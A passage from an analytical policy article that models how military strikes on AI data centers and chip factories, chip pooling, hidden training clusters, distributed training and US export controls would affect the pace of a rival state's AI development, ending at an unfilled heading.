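If the attack comes three years before the target date, the chips destroyed in the first row would have made up only about 6 percent of the project's compute on that date. Three months before the target, the project has already installed four-fifths of the chips it would use, so cutting off deliveries achieves little. Attacking both installed chips and deliveries leaves the project with a tenth of its planned compute and sets it back 10 months, whenever the attack comes. In the model, too, striking data centers as well as factories adds little to the longest delay but makes a late attack much more effective.

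The maximal scenario works best because the effects of the two kinds of attack multiply. Damaged factories produce perhaps a tenth of the planned chips, and the attacker then destroys nine-tenths of those as they come online, leaving about 1% of the planned total. But the attacker would have to keep attacking indefinitely, which is difficult against a country with air defenses and makes it much harder to end the war by negotiation.

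Even a single large attack is demanding. The author expects several dozen targets across data centers and the chip supply chain, and a site can contain several halls or grid connections that the attacker must hit separately. The estimate depends on developers continuing to put most of their chips in a few huge sites. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which supports deterrence, argues that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. This makes them easier to find and hit, but developers could still use more of them.

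### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

The model also simulates a government pooling its remaining compute after an attack. The leading developer receives 90% of the country's surviving chips and 90% of all new ones, and uses them only for AI research and development. In the model, this almost cancels the effect of the medium attack, which destroys both existing compute and chip production.

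To see why, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer has 25. The author assumes that serving customers normally takes 37 percent of the developer's compute, which leaves about 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 90 of the country's 100 units. If the government gives the developer nine of the ten surviving units, and the developer stops serving customers, it can use all nine for research. The project then has only about 43 percent less compute than before, although the country has lost 90 percent.

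If the attacker hits only chip factories, the 100 existing units survive. Pooling them would give the developer 90 units for research, almost six times as many as before. If deliveries fell by nine-tenths and growth rates were the same as above, the developer would have more research compute than originally planned for each of the next 2.7 years, so the attack would speed the project up. The author's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into pooling the country's compute.

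These results assume that a country would pool its compute only after an attack. But a government that believed superintelligence was close might pool its compute anyway. The author argues that the same fears lead one state to strike and another to nationalize. If the country had already pooled its compute, or would have done so without an attack, pooling would offset none of the damage and the strike would cause the full delay.

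In practice, pooling would also be slower and less complete than in the model. The chips are spread over many buildings, and customers rely on many of the chips. A government could reduce both problems before an attack, for example by deciding which services to shut down and improving the connections between sites.

### Differences between the United States and China

The paper describes a successful Chinese strike on American compute as nearly infeasible. The United States has far more compute than China, spread across more places, and China is less able to attack distant targets. Destroying TSMC's factories would also harm China, which relies heavily on legally imported and smuggled Nvidia chips made there. An American counterstrike could then leave China further behind than before.

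China has less violent options. According to an article in Lawfare, Beijing could look for ways to slow American AI if it concluded that a breakthrough was near, and it has already begun to target sensitive American supply chains in response to technology restrictions. China could also restrict exports of rare earths and other critical materials. The modeler considers American dependence on these materials less acute and easier to overcome than China's dependence on chips that the United States can withhold, mostly because the United States could buy rare earths from Australia and Canada or loosen its environmental rules to produce more at home.

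Estimates of China's compute are uncertain. Epoch AI has little data on Chinese clusters, so the author used estimates by Zakaria and Corvino, which imply that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The model lowers this share to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that governments will have partly blocked China from importing, smuggling or remotely using foreign chips.

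If China kept its 14 percent, it would have about 1.6 times as much compute as the model assumes. If effective compute grows 15× a year, that difference equals only about two months of growth. Finding the chips is a larger problem. The model defines each strike by the share of national compute it destroys, such as 90 percent, but an attacker that does not know how many chips China has, or where they are, cannot tell whether it has destroyed 90 percent or 60 percent.

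### How much depends on algorithmic progress

The three-year limit depends on an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research keeps speeding itself up. Once this is under way, even a large loss of chips causes little delay, because better algorithms soon make up for the lost chips. But the explosion needs compute, so an early enough strike could postpone it.

It is unknown whether AI research can sustain itself in this way. If progress slowed sharply after a loss of compute, some of the model's results would change far more than others. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a target one year away, with slower algorithmic progress after the strike.

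| What the attacker destroys | Setback if requirements still fall 6× a year | If they fall 2.4× a year | If they stop falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 1.7 months | 7 months | 2 years |
| 90% of all future deliveries | 5 months | 17 months | 4.4 years |
| Both | 10 months | 21 months | 4.5 years |
| Both, and 90% of the chips that still arrive | 17 months | 35 months | 7 years |

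The first row overstates the effect of slower progress. With deliveries continuing, the project would regain its old number of chips in 8.4 months and could then resume its usual pace of research. If progress fell to 2.4× a year for only those 8.4 months, the setback would be about four months. The model's finding that strikes on data centers alone achieve little therefore holds up fairly well.

The three-year limit is less certain. In the last two rows, chips stay scarce for years, so the effects of slower research can accumulate. Research is unlikely to stop completely, since the country could still use known methods and foreign research, but the delay could exceed three years even if it doesn't. The estimates for the attacks most likely to cause a very long delay also depend most on how a compute shortage affects algorithmic progress, and there is little direct evidence about that.

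Efficiency gains in the model also don't depend on scale. The Transformer's savings roughly double with each tenfold increase in compute, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If the methods a project needs next behaved the same way, a project cut to a tenth of its chips would also get only half the benefit from them. Its effective compute would fall twentyfold instead of tenfold, and the 10-month setback in the earlier table would become 13 months, a much smaller increase than a lasting slowdown in research would cause.

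### Would the construction continue?

Strikes on data centers have little effect in the model because the simulated country keeps building on its original schedule. The paper acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that an enemy might bomb, and that the results describe a government willing to spend whatever it takes to keep to that schedule.

Private developers might not keep building without that support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, not counting any damage. Most builders in the Gulf have kept working after the Iranian strikes, but Iran was not trying to destroy every AI data center in the region. Developers might judge a campaign aimed at AI itself very differently.

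Construction could slow even without an attack. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that companies once rented the compute they needed, then bought tens of thousands of chips, and now have to build large data centers and expand chip factories before they can train bigger models, with each step taking longer to plan and complete. If compute grows more slowly than the model forecasts, existing chips matter more, and destroying them causes a longer delay. Losing 90 percent of existing chips a year before the target would cause a setback of 4 months if compute grows 1.5× a year, compared with 1.7 months if it grows 2.5× a year.

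### What the model leaves out

The attacks in the model destroy only chips and the factories that make them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS review by Oscar Delaney, who also mentored the model's author, describes MAIM as also including strikes on energy infrastructure. Destroying a site's large transformers may disable it for longer than destroying its chips, though the owner could move the chips elsewhere.

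Chip factories also depend on energy. According to Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI*, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has raised electricity costs across much of Asia and Europe but not in the United States. Higher prices are much less severe than a shutdown, but an attacker might be able to reduce chip production by disrupting Taiwan's fuel supply, without bombing a factory. The American data centers that use the chips would still have power.

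A war can also cut off other supplies that chipmakers need. Small Wars Journal reports that Qatar makes more than 38 percent of the world's helium and that the war has left it unable to export liquid helium, which cools the machines that print chips. The model does not estimate how much production such a shortage would prevent or how long it would last. Chipmakers with stocks or other suppliers could keep working for a while, so an attacker could rely less on a shortage than on destroying a factory.

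The model also leaves out attacks on researchers and on the code and saved models that let a project resume work. Losing experienced staff would make it slower to find better algorithms and rebuild clusters, and the remaining chips could not fully make up for the loss. Attacks on people would also be more escalatory than attacks on hardware. The one-to-five-year range is therefore an estimate for a campaign against compute alone, and a wider campaign could cause a longer delay.

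## Could a dangerous model be trained on hardware small enough to hide?

Within about one to four years, better methods could cut the number of chips needed for a given training run from 100,000 to 1,000. Satellite images can't reliably distinguish a site of that size from an ordinary commercial building. But a state training a dangerous model in secret would also have to get the chips without anyone tracing them, keep its staff from talking, and manage with far fewer experiments than its rivals.

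### How quickly the cluster shrinks

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a simple example. If a model takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and compute requirements fall 3× a year, it takes only about 1,000 two years later. In general, if a run needs *N*₀ chips today and requirements fall by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years the same run, lasting equally long on the same type of chip, needs

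*N* = *N*₀/*a*^*t*

chips. The time until *N* chips are enough is therefore ln(*N*₀/*N*)/ln(*a*) years. The table starts from the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
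| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Training on 1,000 chips is the same problem as training after a state has lost 99 percent of its chips. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a state that waits until it can do the run in 90 days would finish about 53 months from now. Starting earlier and accepting a longer run would shorten that only to about 47 months at best.

The two faster rates apply to catching up with a capability someone else already has, while the 6× rate is a better guide for a state trying to be first. A cluster of 100 chips might also gain less from methods that work best at large scale.

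The cluster's power demand can fall faster than the number of calculations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6× more work per watt each year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, that would cut the power needed for the run from 100 megawatts to 1 megawatt in 2.9 years, compared with 4.2 years from algorithmic progress alone. But the state would have to keep buying the newest chips, which are the easiest to trace.

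### If the dangerous level of capability keeps rising

The table assumes a fixed capability target, but the leaders use better methods too. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers with the most compute may therefore continue to have the most capable models. Suppose the leader's cluster starts at 100,000 chips and grows 2.5× a year, while the compute needed to train a given model falls 6× a year. After 2.6 years, 1,000 hidden chips can train the model that once took 100,000. By then the leader has about a million chips, so the hidden cluster has gone from a hundredth of the leader's size to about a thousandth.

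This gap matters only for some dangers. An AI that can help design a biological weapon is just as dangerous even if a rival has a better model. But an AI meant to give its owner military dominance has to beat the rival's AI, which takes more compute as the rival's cluster grows.

MAIM is mainly meant to prevent any state from gaining dominance through AI, so a small hidden cluster threatens it less than the table suggests. The exception would be a hidden AI so good at AI research that it could catch up with larger projects without more chips.

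### What gives a large cluster away

A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 100 megawatts, as much as roughly 90,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which large cooling plants must remove. Building the site takes many months, and suppliers have records of the chips, transformers and cooling equipment.

Investigators can look for each of these signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes satellite and infrared images, data on electricity use, and customs records for key components. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts, which can point inspectors to a suspect site. It also warns that investigators using these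 methods would struggle to find well-hidden data centers with strong security.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared sites of different sizes to see how far the physical signs fade as a site gets smaller. It took its counts of data centers from an earlier study of the industry.

| Size of the site | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
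|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units, also common on commercial buildings | No separate estimate |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a building this small stands out.

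The evidence that satellite images can identify data centers down to about 10 megawatts comes from one open-source project, a classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a lower limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't show.

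Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI clusters draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and many factories. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt cluster. Scher and Thiergart also note that more than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to purposes other than AI, so an investigator who found every data center would still have to work out which ones contained AI chips.

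### How much hardware could stay hidden

Estimates mostly concern the share of the world's chips that governments could account for, not the chance of finding a particular site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, although knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is.

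One analysis concludes that investigators could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if the owners made no effort to hide them. If the owners did try to hide them, investigators could not rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its *Plan A* scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and check each other's compliance. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who helped write the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

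Even these figures would allow a large secret project. About 300,000 chips make up 1.5 percent of 20.2 million, and that is three times the cluster in the example. If a state could make them work together efficiently, it would finish the planned run in a month.

The estimate also assumes cooperation that an attacker would not have. Under the plan, governments could use manufacturers' customer records and send inspectors into each other's data centers. A state preparing to sabotage a rival has to rely on satellites, spies and whatever records it can steal. Surveillance aircraft need access to that country's airspace, and systematic monitoring of electricity use needs help from the rival's power companies. An attacker working alone would probably find a smaller share of the chips.

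Finding the hardware also doesn't show how capable a model it can train. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because it was built with much less infrastructure than leading American models. An observer who counts chips but misses a better algorithm will underestimate what a small cluster can do. A rival might also make the opposite mistake and attack a country that is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, believing that the country is pursuing superintelligence.

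Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect trusted AI inspectors to help once AI needs less hardware. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and might arrive only after a country has passed critical thresholds on the way to superintelligence.

### Training one model at many sites

Distributed training could let a state avoid building a large site. In its simplest form, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange compressed changes to their parameters, average them, and continue from the same updated model. Because these exchanges are rarer and smaller than those inside a cluster, ordinary internet links can carry them.

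*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports what it calls the largest collaborative decentralized pre-training run to date. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and participants could join or leave partway through. The method compresses each update that participants exchange by a factor of more than 146. At two bytes per number, an update to all 72 billion parameters would take up 144 gigabytes uncompressed and about 1 gigabyte compressed.

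*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, reports that each machine computes for about four and a half minutes between exchanges, so communication adds little time. It describes the 72-billion-parameter run as roughly seven times the scale of the previous largest run. The model's test scores are competitive with models trained in ordinary clusters, but those models include Meta's LLaMA 2 from 2023, so the scores don't show that distributed training can produce a frontier model.

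*DiLoCoX* (2025) demonstrated pre-training of a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network. *Agora* (2026) used 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. It divided the model among the machines, so no single machine had to hold all of it.

These runs are still far smaller than frontier training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the run in the example. If compute requirements fall 6× a year, a run of that size could match the example's model in about three and a half years. A state could carry out a larger run, since Covenant-72B relied on voluntary participants and a state could put thousands of its best chips at each site.

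Large companies already train models across several data centers joined by fast connections. Google trained its Gemini models this way, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that one of them used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips in total. Google's fast private network made this much easier than it would be over the ordinary internet.

Splitting training across many sites makes it more expensive. Scher and Thiergart imagine replacing one data center of 100,000 H100s with 20 data centers of 5,000 each. They argue that a state could easily afford this if it made training 30 percent more expensive, a figure they use only as an illustration. The extra cost would probably be larger with very small sites. In a simulation described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), limiting the memory of each unregistered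 cluster nearly doubled the cost of secret frontier training and required five times as many sites.

Algorithmic progress can make up for such losses quickly. At 6× a year, it offsets a 30 percent penalty in less than two months and a doubling of the compute needed in about five months.

The two kinds of progress reinforce each other because better algorithms reduce the total number of chips while distributed training divides them among more places. If a run spread over *n* sites needs *d* times as much compute as a centralized one, each site needs

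*d* · *N*₀/(*n* · *a*^*t*)

chips after *t* years. With 20 sites and a 30 percent penalty, a run that would take 100,000 chips in one place takes 6,500 at each site today. At 6× a year, each site needs only 1,000 after about 12 months. A single site would take 2.6 years to shrink that far. At 3× a year, the times are 1.7 years for the divided run and 4.2 for the single site.

More sites give investigators more chances to find one, but denial requires finding most of them. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of the 20 sites. It has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one, which might prove that the state had broken an agreement, but on average it finds only two. Destroying two sites before training began would lengthen a 90-day run by 10 days, unless the discovery led the attacker to the others. MIRI notes that inspectors at one site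 might find evidence connecting it to the rest of the network.

Consumer chips are a more distant concern. If other machines did as much work as those in *Agora*, the example run would need up to 1.7 million of them for 90 days, or about 47,000 after two years of progress at 6× a year. A state would struggle to hide that many machines, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice attempts to pool large amounts of consumer hardware. But there are a very large number of suitable machines worldwide, and tracking specialized AI chips would not cover them all.

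### A finished model needs far fewer chips

Destroying a training cluster works best before the model is complete. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a copy survives, a state can keep using the model after losing the cluster that trained it. Even if the state agreed to delete every copy, it might have no way to prove that it had.

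An attacker therefore has to find a secret training run before it ends. Afterward, the attacker would need to find every place with enough chips to run the model, which is much harder. Some dangerous projects may not need a full training run. Scher and Thiergart note that if a generally capable model is available but can't yet do a particular dangerous task, a developer might add that ability through further training, which usually takes much less compute.

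A small cluster cannot run many copies of a model. Suppose one copy needs eight chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips can run 125 copies, while a cluster of 100,000 chips can run 12,500. Each copy may handle several tasks at once, so the number of AI workers could be larger, but the ratio between the clusters stays the same. Running 1,000 copies would take 8,000 chips. If the compute needed to run a model falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, Tadepalli's central estimate, those 1,000 copies would fit on 1,000 chips after about 2.3 years.

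A state with a small hidden cluster could use an AI to plan a cyberattack long before it could automate a national research program.

### What a hidden project gives up

AI chips are easier to track than the data centers that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, because so few factories can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this approach remains more effective as compute requirements fall. Registering a chip at the factory is no harder when a dangerous model needs 1,000 chips than when it needs 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it infeasible today to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

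If governments tracked every new chip, a hidden project could use only the chips it already had, but chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Tracking new chips also requires access to the factories that make them. The United States could obtain records from friendly chipmakers, but it couldn't make a rival government disclose what its factories produced.

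A hidden cluster would also have to support experiments. OpenAI reportedly used only a tenth of its compute for final training runs in 2024. If a secret project with 1,000 chips did the same, it would have the equivalent of 100 chips for the final run. If compute requirements fell 6× a year, the project would have to wait 3.9 years to train the example's model instead of 2.6.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on this loss of speed. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group calculated a project with the hidden 1.5 percent of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. That estimate covers the time needed to gain an advantage while monitored projects continue with far more compute, not the time needed to build any dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten also warns that once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of hardware a university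 owns, agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

People may be the hardest part of the project to hide. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and checking financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on an American program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 for reports of financial misconduct.

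Distributing training over very small sites would require more staff. MIRI expects it to take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep all the technicians quiet. That estimate assumes an international agreement that limits the size of unregistered clusters and protects people who report violations. Without an agreement, a state could use fewer and larger sites, and foreign governments would depend more on spies. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories would be much harder for American agencies to infiltrate than Western ones are for China.

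## What do chip export controls show about starving a rival of compute?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the nearest real case of one great power starving another's AI projects of compute. Chinese developers have recently been only about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. This short lag is weak evidence that better algorithms have defeated the controls, because a fivefold shortage of compute would cause a lag of roughly six or seven months at current rates of progress. Chinese developers have also had help from rented and smuggled chips and possibly from American models.

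The controls are much looser than a wartime cutoff. They apply only to chips above certain performance limits, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license exceptions. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for selling some advanced chips to China, such as an independent laboratory test of every shipment.

Chip export controls target China as a whole rather than a single project. BIS says its 2022 and 2023 rules aim to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI. Neither aim depends on what a particular Chinese developer is building, so holding back wouldn't ease the controls on that developer. The controls can show how much starving a rival of compute slows it, but they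 don't test whether the threat of doing so would deter one.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models how falling costs affect leaders and followers. It combines better algorithms and cheaper hardware into one measure of how good a model a developer can train for a given amount spent on compute. As this measure improves, more developers can afford a model of any given quality (the access effect), and developers who keep spending the same amount get better models (the performance effect). For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could aim for a much better program.

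Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a follower has 10,000. Neither buys more, and compute requirements fall by a factor of six each year for both. The table gives each side's effective compute, measured in chips at today's efficiency.

| Time | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| After 1 year | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| After about 15 months | 1 million | 100,000 |
| After 2 years | 3.6 million | 360,000 |

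The follower matches the leader's starting level after 15 months, but by then the leader is ten times ahead again. If requirements fell 16× a year, the follower would need only 10 months, and the leader would still be ten times ahead. In general, if the leader has *R* times as much compute and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, the follower's lag is

lag = ln(*R*)/ln(*G*) years

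Faster progress shortens the lag without changing *R*. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind and still have far less compute.

An embargo breaks two assumptions in Pilz and colleagues' model, that every developer's spending stays constant and that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others and may keep some advances to themselves. An embargo widens the gap further because the follower can't buy the newest chips, although it can still use published algorithms.

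If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *H* each year, where *H* is less than *G*, the follower falls another 1 − ln(*H*)/ln(*G*) years behind each year. The next table assumes that the leader's chip stock grows 2.5× a year, as in earlier examples, and that both sides have the same methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly increase in lag if the follower's chip stock grows 1.5× a year | Yearly increase in lag if it stops growing |
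|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months | 12 months |
| 3× | 3.0 months | 5.5 months |
| 6× | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 16× | 1.7 months | 3.0 months |

If methods did not improve, a complete embargo would halt the follower's progress, and its lag would grow by a year every year. If compute requirements fall 6× a year and the follower gets new methods as quickly as the leader, the same embargo adds only about four months to the lag each year. Falling requirements therefore remove about two-thirds of the embargo's effect on the lag. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the fall in the follower's requirements to 2.4× a year, the embargo would add about eight months a year.

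The value of a lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model is now of little use and followers can catch up completely. In algorithmic trading, even a slight speed advantage can bring large profits. A leader may also be able to defend against a follower's weaker models, such as by finding and fixing software flaws first. But even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

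Epoch AI argues that better algorithms will probably lead to more spending on compute. A method that works in very large training runs makes those runs more worthwhile, and cheaper AI can replace other things companies pay for, such as labor. Spending on AI compute has risen by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms have improved rapidly, so efficiency has not prevented the rise, though this doesn't show that efficiency caused it. As a counterexample, Epoch AI notes that spending on computers reached about 1 percent of GDP in 2000 and then declined, although computers kept getting cheaper. It expects AI to be different if AI can automate a large share of human work.

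A developer under an embargo has the same reasons as other developers to buy more chips but can't buy them. When DeepSeek publishes a method that works at large scale, American companies can use it on far more hardware than DeepSeek has.

### What DeepSeek did with restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best-known example of efficiency under export controls. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Pre-training took less than two months, and full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse.

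Some observers doubted DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests them against standard formulas for training compute. For a model of V3's size trained on the same amount of data, the formulas give about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to the total DeepSeek disclosed. DeepSeek also supplied the model size and the amount of data, so the test can show that its figures are consistent with each other and with known methods, but not that they are complete.

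Epoch AI says that DeepSeek's V3 used about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, but sees this as part of a long trend rather than a sudden break. The comparison also somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement if, as Shah argued, Meta used more compute to make up for inefficient methods.

DeepSeek could at first have bought Nvidia's H800 legally. Swanson and Tobin explain in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that Nvidia designed the chip for China to fall just under the 2022 limits, and that it gave Chinese companies practically the same results as the banned chips. The US government took about a year to ban the H800 too, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. DeepSeek had also acquired at least 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2021, before the controls began.

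The $5.6 million covers pre-training, an extension that lets the model handle longer texts, and post-training, but not the experiments that led to V3's design. Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions* relays a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips for its next major model, R1, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If so, V3's final run used only about 4 percent of those chips. V3 shows that a state that already had the design could train a good model on 2,000 chips, but a developer with only 2,000 chips might not have been able to produce the design.

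In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1, which was built on V3, came close to the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1. Its planned successor, R2, then stalled. Tom's Hardware attributes this to a shortage of the H20, another chip Nvidia weakened for China. The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. But the same article says DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not yet satisfied with what R2 could do, so chips may not have been the only cause.

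DeepSeek also tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies for a later flagship model. The results weren't good enough, so it switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The company is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 succeeds, it will show that a country under embargo can train a leading model mainly on its own chips.

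### Is a six-month lag short?

The six-month figure is rough, but we can compare it with the lag we would expect from China's shortage of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14 percent were in China, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If effective compute grows 15× a year on both sides (2.5× from more chips and 6× from better methods), the expected lag is 7.4 months. If methods instead improve 3× a year, the expected lag is 10 months, and if they improve 16× a year, it is 5.5 months.

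The short lag is therefore compatible with controls having kept China far behind in compute. It is weak evidence either way, because American companies' private methods could lengthen the lag, and it could be shortened by copying from American models or by Chinese companies renting chips in other countries, which don't count as clusters in China.

China's total compute is also very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates. One adds up the chips China bought, smuggled, made or could use remotely, and the other infers the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only within an order of magnitude. A threefold error would change the predicted lag by about five months, nearly as much as the lag itself.

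The Decoder reports that Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of Chinese companies overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent at most. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, expects China to remain a fast follower as long as the United States keeps its lead in compute. His reason, which Pilz and colleagues also give, is that reaching any given capability takes less compute over time, but reaching a new one takes more.

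### Chips that the controls did not stop

Chinese developers got much of their compute by getting around the controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that rented foreign chips make up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, an analyst at Hutong Research puts the rented share at about 30 percent. These chips let Chinese developers train larger models and run more experiments, so the resulting progress is not evidence that algorithms had replaced hardware.

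Renting grew out of a gap in the export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent them in data centers elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but its May guidance (BIS, 2026) still did not require legitimate data center operators to stop what they were already doing.

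A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes most of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a license to supply any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work count as one, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting a training run among several sites. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a Chinese customer.

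Smuggling and renting may overlap. Hindustan Times reports that one target of the new rule is Megaspeed, which built data centers in Southeast Asia and, according to people familiar with the situation, arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to go to China. Chinese companies have built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, though industry insiders say these clusters fall far short of training demand.

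Some of China's compute shortage is its own choice. Nvidia received American licenses to sell some H200s to Chinese customers, but Beijing wants companies to use domestic chips. The Straits Times cites a report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the shipment's compute equals roughly a fifth of China's total, as estimated by ChinaTalk. If Beijing believed it was in a decisive race, it could let these chips in at once.

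### What developers report about shortages

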